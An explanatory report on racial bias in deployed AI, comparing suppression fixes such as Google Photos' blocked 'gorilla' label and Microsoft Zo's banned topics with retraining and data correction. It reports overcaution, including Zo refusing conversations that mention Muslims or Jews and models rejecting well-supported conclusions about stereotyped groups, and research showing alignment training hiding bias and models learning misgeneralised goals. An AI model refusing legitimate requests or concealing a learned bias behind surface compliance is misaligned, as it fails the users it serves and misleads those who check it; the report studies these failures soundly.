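# Suppression fixes and representational fixes for racial bias in deployed AI

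## Two kinds of fix and what each predicts

Racial bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a pattern of describing, ranking or judging people differently because of their race, usually to the disadvantage of one group. People have found it in photo apps, advertising platforms, medical software, hiring tools and chatbots. Programmers build these systems by collecting many examples and running a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs fit the examples. They rarely write bias in themselves, but any prejudice in the examples can pass into the weights.

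The maker of an AI system can't remove a racist output by deleting a line of code, but can try two kinds of fix. A *suppression fix* blocks or alters the system's inputs or outputs and leaves what it has learned in place. A *representational fix* changes what the system has learned, by retraining it, correcting its training data or prediction target, or editing its internals. "Representational" refers to internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside a model that stand for something in its input, such as a person's race.

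### The common forms

The bluntest suppression fix is to delete a label. After Google's photo app tagged Black people as gorillas, Google removed "gorilla" from the app's possible tags. The maker of a chatbot can ban a word such as "Muslim", so that the chatbot changes the subject whenever a message contains it. A lender can remove race from the model's inputs, although the model may still pick it up from a *proxy*, an input such as a postcode, a name or a dialect that carries information about race without naming it. An operator can add text to the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's message) or insert a word such as "diverse" into the user's request.

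One representational fix is to retrain a face-analysis program on photographs that include more dark-skinned women. Developers can also correct the data, for instance by swapping the groups named in stereotyped sentences and training on the result. Correcting the target means changing the quantity the model learns to predict. A hospital looking for its sickest patients can train a model on measures of illness instead of past spending, which tends to be low for people with poor access to care. An *internal edit* changes a finished model's representations or weights for one concept. For example, in *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) overwrote a language model's activations (the values its units take while it processes text) for the words "black" and "white" with activations from a prompt that was plainly about race.

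A developer can often apply a suppression fix within hours, can say which outputs it blocks, and runs little risk of breaking something elsewhere in the system. Retraining a large model takes longer and may unintentionally change other behaviour.

### Why retraining does not settle the matter

Retraining is sometimes not a representational fix, though it looks like the clearest case of one. After a language model's general training, its developers usually add *alignment training*, which teaches the model which answers people prefer, often from human ratings. These ratings apply only to the answers, so a model can earn good ratings either by losing a prejudice or by learning not to voice it.

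In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) raised this worry about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They examined two methods intended to remove gender bias from embeddings and concluded that the effect was "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it", because the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected the bias.

Research on language models suggests the same. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared the small model GPT-2 before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of alignment training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The trained model produced less toxic text, but its weights had barely changed (every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value), and the weight vectors that promote toxic text were still there. Many small changes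 had combined to make the model bypass those vectors. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) studied four models and argued that one popular explanation is incomplete, namely that the training damps a handful of "toxic neurons". The mechanism is still disputed.

The closest match to the distinction between suppression and representational fixes comes from research on culture. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues put survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. When a model refused, they read the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers. On the 29 most sensitive questions, the withheld answers matched polling from those countries slightly better than the answers models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). In one model, OLMo-32B, the refusal rate on these questions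 rose from 9% to 36% over three stages of training, while the answers it did give stayed about as accurate. Weakening the internal signal for refusal led the model to give the answer it had already encoded.

Zahraei and colleagues classed 11 of the 29 questions as suppression failures. On nine others, the models answered readily but wrongly, and the team expects only new training data to help with those. The evidence is limited because it concerns national values rather than race, and because the gap in average accuracy did not reappear on a wider set of 222 questions. It still shows that a wrong or missing answer can come from either suppression or faulty representation, and that the two need different remedies.

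Even with more thorough output testing, a maker may not be able to tell whether a fix removed a bias or only suppressed it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this doubt in the setting of "unlearning", where developers try to make a model forget something. It derives an upper bound on how much an observer can learn about a sensitive concept from the model's output, and a lower bound on how much information about the concept remains in the internal states. A developer can make the upper bound very low by making the decoder, the stage that turns internal states into words, insensitive to the concept, but the lower bound depends only on the rest of the network. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, investigated the same concern experimentally. They located the internal features for a class of input that a model had supposedly unlearned, strengthened those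 features while the model ran, and measured how much of the lost ability returned. Even models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy of the model after its general training) showed high recovery.

The method a developer used therefore gives researchers only a first guess at whether a fix is suppressive or representational. To classify it more reliably, they have to examine how the system behaves afterwards and, where they have access, its internals.

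### What to expect from each

A suppression fix is a rule with a trigger, so the old behaviour should stop where the trigger fires and continue everywhere else. Users should still encounter it when they reword the request or ask about a related category that the rule's author did not list. The rule is also likely to block some legitimate uses, because they can look like harmful ones on the surface. Since the learned association remains, the behaviour should return when someone removes the rule.

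The harm to legitimate uses can be measured. Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Wrong Kind of Right*, wrote 2,032 pairs of short scenarios in which the text plainly supports a negative conclusion about a person, such as that they can't be trusted with children. The scenarios in each pair differ only in the person's group. All 25 models tested sometimes accepted the conclusion about one person and rejected it about the member of a stereotyped group. The models' error rates ranged from 4.7% to 18.9%, while seven human annotators never made the error. On the 230 pairs about race or ethnicity, the rates ranged from zero to 28.6%. Adding one sentence to the prompt, of the form "It is not okay to assume...", raised the rate in every model, by 2.6 to 64.3 percentage points. In the open models whose internals the team examined, the supported answer emerged in the middle layers, but the final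 layers overrode it.

Models that held back could still be prejudiced. GPT-5.4-nano, which made this error most often, also made the reverse error in a quarter of cases, accepting the negative conclusion about the stereotyped person and rejecting it about the other person.

A representational fix should do better on *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are unlike those used to train the system or test the fix. If the system has learned something different about people, the fix doesn't depend on developers foreseeing the particular wording, and legitimate uses should survive because no trigger blocks them. But the fix does depend on the new data. If the developers hardly sampled a group or setting, the system has little to learn the correction from, and the old pattern may persist there.

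Correcting data about one group can also increase bias about others. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues trained models on text after removing stereotyped sentences, removing group names or swapping the groups. Measured stereotyping of the targeted group fell, but stereotyping or its reverse often rose for other groups, some of them in unrelated categories. Training a model to misbehave on one narrow task may also carry over, spreading misbehaviour to unrelated tasks, according to research in *Nature* summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

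### Goal misgeneralisation

A model trained on good examples can still learn the wrong lesson. One way this happens is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a rule that fits its training examples but differs from the rule its makers intended, and then follows the wrong rule competently in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) supplied the term in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They distinguish it from ordinary breakdown because the system still has the abilities that the intended task needs, but applies them to something else.

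In one example, they prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten sample dialogues in which it had to evaluate sums such as *j* + *o* − 6 by first asking for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before it gave the total. The ten samples were equally consistent with two rules, "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering", and the model's behaviour matched the second.

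Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and a later version of the paper adopted the term from Shah and colleagues. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, so a few examples that fit only the intended rule can help more than many that also fit the unintended one.

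Goal misgeneralisation differs from goal misspecification, in which the maker rewards the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two can occur together. Training against racism could easily produce both. Raters may reward an evasive answer as if it were fair, and the model may then learn something even narrower than what they rewarded.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) offers a small mathematical model of how training favours some rules over others. In the model, the system is a mixture of fixed rules. Rule *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and earns an average reward *r*ᵢ on the training tasks, and *R* is the average reward of the whole mixture. Each weight depends on an adjustable score, and training changes the score of rule *i* at the rate *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*). The weight of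 any rule that earns less than the best one falls towards zero. If two rules tie for best, the one that began with the larger weight gains faster because of the factor *w*ᵢ, so its lead grows. The equation has no term for how the rules behave outside the training tasks.

Barzdukas and colleagues designed their experiment to exaggerate the effect. They taught a small model two personas. "Alice" answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from the marks. They then trained the model further, rewarding correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the B questions, but the training had selected the persona that refuses them. The researchers caution that natural failures may look quite different.

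### Five rules that the same examples could teach

Suppose that raters mark down slurs, insulting comparisons and sneering generalisations, and reward polite answers without them. At least five rules would score well on these examples but give different results on inputs that the examples do not cover. Four such inputs show the differences: a photograph of a real gorilla; a request for a picture of German soldiers in 1943, who were almost all white; a text in African American English, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak; and a question about who is at risk of sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder more common among people with ancestors from malarial regions, including much of Africa.

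| Rule learned | Photo of a real gorilla | German soldiers, 1943 | Text in African American English | Question about sickle-cell disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid certain words | Withholds the correct label | Accurate picture, unless the request contains a listed word | Reacts to listed words; any low opinion of the dialect remains | Omits words such as "Black" or "African", and part of the answer with them |
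| Refuse whatever looks like a test of prejudice | Correct label | Accurate picture; possible refusal if the request mentions race | Nothing looks like a test, so any learned prejudice against the dialect shows | Possible refusal or lecture |
| Ignore race | Correct label | Follows the historical pictures in its training data | Takes no account of the link between dialect and race, and may mark the writer down | Leaves out ancestry |
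| Show all groups equally often | Correct label | Soldiers of many races, which is false | No guidance on how to judge a single text | Presents the disease as equally common everywhere, which is false |
| Judge people alike when only race or a proxy differs | Correct label | Accurate picture | Same verdict as for the same content in standard English | States the facts about ancestry; unclear for an individual patient |

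The dialect column most clearly separates the last rule from the others, because only that rule tells a system to look past the proxy. But even the last rule has trouble with the sickle-cell column. Two patients with the same symptoms who differ only in ancestry have different risks, yet the rule, read literally, would require the same estimate for both. A sensible doctor uses ancestry only as medical evidence. Examples of insults and polite replies are unlikely to teach a model this qualification.

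Some evidence suggests that models have learned a rule for responding to tests of prejudice. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with about 45,000 prompts, ranging from open questions about which group should lead to fill-in-the-blank sentences. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused to attach a negative description to a race 13.6% of the time and a positive one 3.4% of the time, although a positive stereotype of one race also implies a ranking of the others. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the direct questions about authority and resources but only 1.6% of sentence completions. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, and not all their scores support their main claim that models counter stereotypes when a question is open about its purpose. When models did answer the direct questions, they picked the stereotyped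 option 98% of the time, more often than in sentence completion. The evidence is stronger that refusals depend on how a question looks.

The case for "ignore race" rests on a more controlled experiment. Sun and colleagues used 9,232 prompts to compare Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training. *Overt bias* shows when someone asks a system about a racial group directly. They measured it by asking the model how far it agreed that, say, "black" goes with "revolver". *Covert bias* shows in a system's judgements when the input only implies race. They measured it by having the model sort "black" and "white" between words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Alignment training cut the overt measure from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the covert measure, on which 50% would mean no preference, rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

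The internals of a smaller Llama model suggested a reason. In these ambiguous word games, the aligned version represented "black" and "white" as colours, while the unaligned version kept both the colour and the racial meaning. Restoring the racial meaning with the internal edit described earlier lowered covert bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. That is still far from even, and the result covers only one family of models and one ambiguous pair of words. Sun and colleagues suspect that the edit works because representing race triggers the model's safety training. If so, the edit helped by making a suppression rule fire more often and did not remove the association between "black" and "revolver".

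### The dispute over ignoring race

People disagree about the intended rule too. On one view, racism means treating people differently by race, so the cure is to ignore race. On another, ignoring race is part of the problem, because institutions that do so pass on the racial disadvantages that already exist in society. Sun and colleagues take the second view, citing research on people that suggests race blindness can do more harm than good. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, note that work on algorithmic fairness has usually taken the colour-blind view. They built a benchmark of 16,000 questions where group differences can matter, tested ten models on it, and concluded that recognising such differences is a separate dimension of fairness, on which existing methods for reducing bias may backfire.

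Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, used four parts of that benchmark to study why models do badly on it. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier judgement. They tested ten models with a two-step method, in which the model first decides whether group membership should matter in a case and then answers. This method beat every alternative in 28 of 40 comparisons.

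People can disagree about which answers in these tests are correct. One question asks whether to try to raise the share of Black or of white Americans among college teachers. The answer key gives Black Americans, because they are under-represented. For sewing-machine operators, where the balance is roughly even, the correct answer is "neither". A person who believes that fairness means equal treatment would answer "neither" both times and be marked wrong on the question about teachers. Wang and colleagues therefore separate questions of fact from questions of value. The sickle-cell question is one of fact, and the question about teachers is one of value. Human raters who differ over values will reward different answers during alignment training, so a model that ignores race may have learned what some of them meant to teach.

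## Google Photos: deleting the gorilla label

The Google Photos case is easier to judge than most because people who disagree about whether an AI system should ever consider race still agree that a photo app should not label a Black person a gorilla. It also has a long record, because journalists tested Google's 2015 fix in 2018 and again in 2023.

### The report and the first fix

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. The app sorted a user's pictures into folders by what they showed, such as "dogs" or "birthday party". In late June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, found a folder named "gorillas" in his account. It held more than 80 photos of a friend, who is Black, taken at a concert nearly a year earlier (Metz, 2021, *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*). Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter.

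Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Yonatan Zunger, one of its chief architects, replied directly to Alciné, who told Mashable that the label had disappeared from his app within 15 hours. USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) adds that a first fix failed and that Google then decided not to tag any photo "gorilla". The Guardian Nigeria reported that Google was still clearing up its search results, a separate output, according to Zunger.

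Zunger also promised "longer-term fixes", in remarks quoted by Rappler. One was "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", a representational fix. The other was a list of "words to be careful about in photos of people". This would be a narrower suppression fix than deleting the label, because the app could still label photos of real gorillas. But it would work only if the app first detected the person in the photo, which it had just failed to do more than 80 times.

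### The tests of 2018 and 2023

For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), WIRED tested the app on 40,000 images, many of them of animals. The app easily found pandas and poodles but returned "no results" for four primate words. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" in searches and tags after the 2015 incident and was now also blocking the other three words. The block applied only to the words, so users could still find capuchin and colobus monkeys if they left out "monkey". When WIRED uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas, some appeared in searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo".

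The second test, in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), used only 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. The app found cats and kangaroos, but the only primates it found were lemurs, which are more distantly related to humans than apes are.

| Date | Words that Google blocked or that found nothing | Primate words that still worked |
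|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Gorilla | No published test |
| 2018 | Gorilla, chimp, chimpanzee, monkey | Baboon, gibbon, marmoset, orangutan; capuchin and colobus without "monkey" |
| 2023 | Gorilla, chimpanzee, monkey, baboon, orangutan | Lemur |

Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" worked in 2018 but failed in 2023, so Google had evidently widened the block. The test was small, and a search might fail because a photo was unclear, but Google's spokesman, Michael Marconi, confirmed that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape.

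WIRED also uploaded more than 10,000 images from facial-recognition research to see how the app handled people. Searches for "black man", "black woman" and "black person" returned black-and-white photographs, sorted correctly by gender but not by race. "African american" returned a single picture of a grazing antelope. Only "afro" and "African" seemed to favour people with darker skin, and those results were mixed. WIRED did not establish whether Google had blocked racial terms or had never trained the app to use them. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a good reason to leave them out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, where they point out that a system which tags people by social group reinforces the belief that such groups are fixed and visible in a person's appearance.

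According to WIRED, Google let some of its other public systems detect gorillas, including in its cloud-computing business. Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with a photo, did not name a gorilla in either test, but in 2023 it responded to a photo of a gorilla with similar photos of gorillas. Its internal representations could distinguish gorillas from other things, so the missing name suggests suppression.

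The Lens result does not show that Google has fixed the original error, because a system can recognise every gorilla and still mislabel some Black people as gorillas. Nobody outside Google can check the Photos app for this error while the label is disabled.

No newsroom or research group appears to have published a repeat of the test since 2023. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database's entry on the missing primate labels, *Incident 587*, still listed only the New York Times article. The Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* claims that the block is still in place but describes no test. Google has meanwhile rebuilt the search. *Improved search in Google Photos* (Aspinall, 2024) announced that users could type descriptions instead of keywords, and that some people in the US would get early access to Ask Photos, a conversational search that uses Google's Gemini models. Google later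 brought the older keyword search into Ask Photos. It is not known whether the block survived these changes.

### How deleting a label works

An image classifier gives each possible label a score. In this invented example, the scores add up to 1, and the app shows the highest-scoring label if its score is at least 0.10. For a photo of a Black woman, the scores are gorilla 0.46, chimpanzee 0.24, person 0.20 and dog 0.10. For a photo of a gorilla, they are gorilla 0.80, chimpanzee 0.15, person 0.03 and dog 0.02.

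| Change | Label on the woman's photo | Label on the gorilla's photo |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gorilla (0.46) | Gorilla (0.80) |
| Delete "gorilla" | Chimpanzee (0.24) | Chimpanzee (0.15) |
| Delete both ape labels | Person (0.20) | No label |
| Show an ape label only if it scores 0.50 or more | Person (0.20) | Gorilla (0.80) |
| Hold back ape labels if "person" scores 0.10 or more | Person (0.20) | Gorilla (0.80) |
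| Retrain on more varied photos | Person (0.90) | Gorilla (0.80) |

Deleting "gorilla" doesn't change the model's scores, so the woman's label becomes "chimpanzee", which is also an insult. Deleting both ape labels hides the error, but the model still assigns 0.70 of its score for the woman to apes. The real gorilla then gets no label, because its scores for "person" and "dog" are below the minimum. Only retraining changes the scores, and the 0.90 in the last row holds only if retraining works.

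On these two photos, the two narrower suppression rules work as well as retraining, but they could easily fail on others. The first would fail on a photo of a woman if the model gave "gorilla" a score of 0.60. The second would fail if "person" scored only 0.05, and it would also remove the gorilla label from a photo of a tourist standing beside a gorilla.

Google has used a fix like the first rule. In April 2020 its image-labelling service, Google Vision, labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that Google adjusted the confidence scores for firearms, and that the "gun" label no longer appeared on the picture three days later. Google said it had found such mistakes across a range of skin tones and "no evidence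 of systemic bias". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher who tried several images herself, also thought the case might be one of inaccuracy rather than bias.

Changing the list of labels a model can choose from can make it look much better or worse. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) audited CLIP, a model that matches images to whatever labels a user supplies. Researchers gave it photographs of faces and a list that included crime-related labels as well as "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". CLIP put 4.9% of the faces into one of these four animal classes, and the rate ranged from zero to 14.4% across seven racial categories. When the researchers added the label "child", without retraining the model, it put far fewer people under 20 into the animal or crime-related classes.

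A block list also has to be long. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) lists 20 labels that would be harmful if a model applied them to a person: 18 names of apes and monkeys, plus "cockroach" and "pig". It does not present the list as final. For some people in the study, a version of CLIP chose a harmful label in every video of them.

Even that list leaves out "animal" and "mammal". In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril compared two versions of a cartoon image. An iPhone filed only the version with darker-skinned characters under "Animals", and Google Vision labelled only that version "Mammal". When Kayser-Bril tried more cartoon characters in Google Vision, darkening the skin was usually enough to change a human label to an animal one. Google called the original result unacceptable. The test covered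 only a few drawings and did not use Google Photos, but it found a closely related error that blocking ape and monkey labels would not prevent.

Newer models can also make this mistake when the input is unusual. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-3 correctly described an upright portrait of an elderly man. When the portrait was turned on its side, the model described "a very old proboscis monkey", and when it was upside down, a gorilla. The paper attributes these errors to the man's wrinkles, so they are weak evidence about race, but they show that a model that describes ordinary photos correctly can still confuse people with apes in out-of-distribution ones.

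### What caused the error

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the company had not included enough photos of Black people in its training data and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Zunger's promise to improve recognition of dark-skinned faces fits the first explanation. But Alciné recalls that some public figures defended Google at the time by saying it had taken care to include "diverse people".

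Testing the employees' account would require retraining the 2015 model with more photos of Black people and counting the errors again. Google has published no such comparison. The account is plausible, but it better explains why a model would be uncertain about dark-skinned faces than why this one labelled them "gorilla". The model may have relied on colour and shape.

A model can also learn the insult from its training data. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) examined LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, and found dehumanising depictions of Black people among the images captioned "gorilla". LAION did not exist in 2015, so it cannot explain Alciné's folder. But where captions contain the insult, adding more of the same data would strengthen the association.

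The way developers combine their data can have a similar effect even if every label is correct. Metz describes how Clarifai, a New York start-up, trained a pornography filter on pornographic images and ordinary stock photos. White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography, so the filter was learning to classify images of Black people as pornographic. Adding more photos of Black people would have helped only if they were added to the stock photos.

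Kayser-Bril gives several possible causes for the Apple and Google labels he tested, including unbalanced data and racist tagging by the people who labelled the images. He argues that only an independent audit could show which causes were responsible. Alciné (2025), in *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent*, doubts that collecting data is enough. He argues that a company can gather enough photos to pass its own checks and still repeat old assumptions about who a camera is for.

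The lack of testing explains why Google missed the error, but not why the model made it. Years later, according to a former employee's account in The New York Times, employees testing Google's Nest security camera found that it mistook some Black people for animals, and the company fixed the fault before release. So Google's work on Photos had not prevented a similar error in another product.

### Apple, Amazon and Facebook

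Apple Photos behaved much like Google Photos in the 2023 test. It found most animals, including lemurs, but no apes or monkeys. A search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, so the evidence for a deliberate block comes from these results.

Amazon Photos returned results for every animal, but a search for gorillas brought up a range of primates. Amazon had apparently kept the gorilla label and accepted less precise results. The test used 44 images, too few to measure how often the app would confuse a person with an ape. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals, so its results give no information about primates in particular.

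Facebook made a related error in 2021. People who had watched a Daily Mail video featuring Black men saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates", as Engadget's *Facebook AI mislabels video of Black men as 'Primates' content* reported. Facebook apologised for an "unacceptable error", switched off the whole topic-recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). This was a wider suppression fix than Google's, since it stopped all topic recommendations, including useful ones and insulting ones that nobody had yet reported.

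### When deletion is reasonable

Marconi defended the block, saying that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, agreed. She told The New York Times that people rarely need an app to label a gorilla, whereas one mistake can do great social damage.

Katzman and colleagues explain that neither the word "gorilla" nor a photo of a Black person is objectionable alone, but that pairing them is harmful because it repeats a long history of likening Black people to apes. Alciné writes that because of the episode, he had to hide his friend's identity for two years and moved from New York to California.

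The size of the service strengthens the defence of deleting the labels. Suppose an app holds *N* photos of people and gives a fraction *p* of them an ape label, and each of these errors does harm *H*. Users make *M* searches for apes, each worth *B* to them. Deleting the labels does more good than harm if *N* × *p* × *H* is greater than *M* × *B*. Aspinall reports that nearly half a billion people search their Google Photos every month. If each of them had 1,000 photos of people (an invented figure) and the app mislabelled only one in a billion, about 500 photos of people would still be labelled as apes.

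But the calculation supports keeping the label off only while *p* is high enough, and better training could lower it. Mitchell herself favoured removing the label "at least for a while". Google says it has since diversified its image collections, but it has not published an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the block was still necessary in 2023. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple might by then have been able to distinguish primates from people but feared for their reputations. A company's reputation is a weaker reason to withhold a feature than harm to the people it insults.

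Permanently deleting a label is easiest to justify when users hardly need it, the mistake is gravely insulting and the developer cannot show that the mistake has become rare enough. "Gorilla" in a private photo collection meets the first two conditions. Users of a security system do need the label "gun", which is a reason to raise the confidence score required to apply the label instead of deleting it. Katzman and colleagues warn that removing tags tied to a group's identity, such as "menorah", can make the group invisible. Deleting "gorilla" avoids this problem because the label is not tied to any human group's identity.

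Removing the label may harm blind people more than sighted people. Image tags are often used to produce text descriptions, and a blind visitor to a zoo can't scroll through the pictures to find the one the app failed to name. Katzman and colleagues suggest that developers who serve blind users might consider a missing tag worse than a wrong one. They are discussing tags for social groups, and their argument doesn't fully apply to apes, because a blind user who hears a friend described as a gorilla can't look at the photo to see that the description is wrong. A simple improvement would be for the app to explain that it doesn't name apes, since "no results" is false when the photos are there.

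Deleting the label also disadvantages people who rely on similar technology elsewhere. Ordóñez asked, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" Police use computer vision to look for suspects and carmakers use it for navigation, but they can't learn whether their own systems make the error from a photo app that no longer displays it. Google could keep the label blocked for users, test the unblocked model privately on photos of people, and publish how often it labels them as apes, broken down by skin tone.

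## Banned words in chatbots, training text and toxicity filters

Google's block covered a few animal names in one photo app, but developers of text systems have banned words more widely, hoping to keep out all racist language. Microsoft blocked topics in a chatbot, and the makers of a large training dataset removed every web page that contained a listed word. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, instead trained a program to judge how offensive a whole comment was, but that program also learned to react to single words.

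### Tay and Zo

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a fun-loving young woman, on Twitter and other services. Tay learned from its conversations and had a "repeat after me" function that let users dictate its tweets. Organised trolls fed it racist slogans, Tay repeated them, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*.

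Microsoft released Zo, its next English-language chatbot after Tay, on a single messaging app in December 2016 (Fortune, 2016). eWeek found Zo harder than Tay to trick into making objectionable remarks.

A Quartz reporter chatted with Zo for more than a year, until July 2018. Zo shut down the conversation whenever the reporter mentioned Jews, Arabs, Muslims, the Middle East or a well-known American politician, whatever the context. Zo responded sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes", but replied to "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" by saying it had no interest in discussing religion. It also dismissed a remark that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah", yet chatted cheerfully about going to church on Sunday. If the reporter persisted with a blocked topic, Zo left the conversation.

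This was one person's experience rather than a systematic test, but the two messages about bullying differ only in the words "for being Muslim", so those words must have changed the reply. Microsoft told Quartz that it used machine learning, rules and live human input to reduce bias, so the trigger may have been a trained classifier rather than a list of banned words.

Other prejudiced remarks got through. In a BuzzFeed News test described in Raw Story's *Microsoft 'Zo' chatbot smears Qur'an as 'very violent'* (2017), Zo declined to discuss the politician Sarah Palin because people "say some awful things" about politics. When the reporter then typed "healthcare", Zo attacked the Qur'an. The word had not triggered the block, and nothing stopped Zo from raising a sensitive subject itself. Microsoft said it had corrected the errors, according to Entrepreneur.

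After Quartz asked Microsoft about the blocked topics in 2018, Zo began trying to change the subject when the reporter typed "Jews" or "Arabs", but it still eventually left the conversation. Most of the other blocks stayed in place.

Microsoft had good reason to be cautious after Tay. Quartz concedes that even people can struggle to tell a friendly "We're all Jews here" from a hostile "They're all Jews here". But the block disadvantaged Muslim and Jewish teenagers, who belonged to groups that the trolls had used Tay to abuse.

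Microsoft could also have fixed the weakness that the trolls exploited, which was that anyone could teach Tay. Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz that a human supervisor has to approve anything its chatbots retain for all users. She said that trolls had organised on the anonymous forum 4chan to corrupt one of them, Mitsuku, and had failed. Kunze was describing her own product, but such a check controls what the chatbot learns without stopping users from mentioning a bar mitzvah.

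### The C4 blocklist

Removing text before training is a representational fix because it changes what the model learns. But if developers use banned words to choose which text to remove, the fix can cause the same errors as Zo's block.

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a large collection of web pages used to train language models such as T5. Its makers filtered a snapshot of the web from April 2019. One filter discarded every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

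Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which is under 8% of the pages but about a fifth of the text. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, and the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. In a small sample that the team read, 36% of the removed pages mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

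They then estimated which variety of English each page used, with a statistical model based on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English (the model's label for wording typical of tweets from Hispanic areas), 6.2% in white-aligned English and 7.2% in all other varieties.

These rates probably include some misclassified pages. The statistical model classifies pages by vocabulary, and the blocklist includes at least one word, a reclaimed racial slur, that the model strongly associates with African American English. The blocklist removed every page with that word, and the model was more likely to classify those pages as African American English, whoever wrote them.

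C4 would contain very little African American English even without the blocklist. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the pages that remain after filtering and, judging by the removal rate, would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. A developer who dropped the blocklist would still need to look for more text in the dialect.

The blocklist also left in prejudice expressed without banned words. Dodge and colleagues asked UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, 294,000 questions comparing ethnic groups. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver, without giving any evidence. Across such questions, the model favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arab people. C4 had a similar slant. Of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This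 is only a correlation, since the team did not retrain the model on different text to see whether its answers changed.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to clean web text. They expect models trained on the filtered pages to work poorly for people whose writing the blocklists removed, but they did not measure this.

### Perspective and the names of groups

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service that scores the toxicity of comments between 0 and 1. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. News sites such as The New York Times used the service to help moderate their comment sections.

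Early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had marked as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

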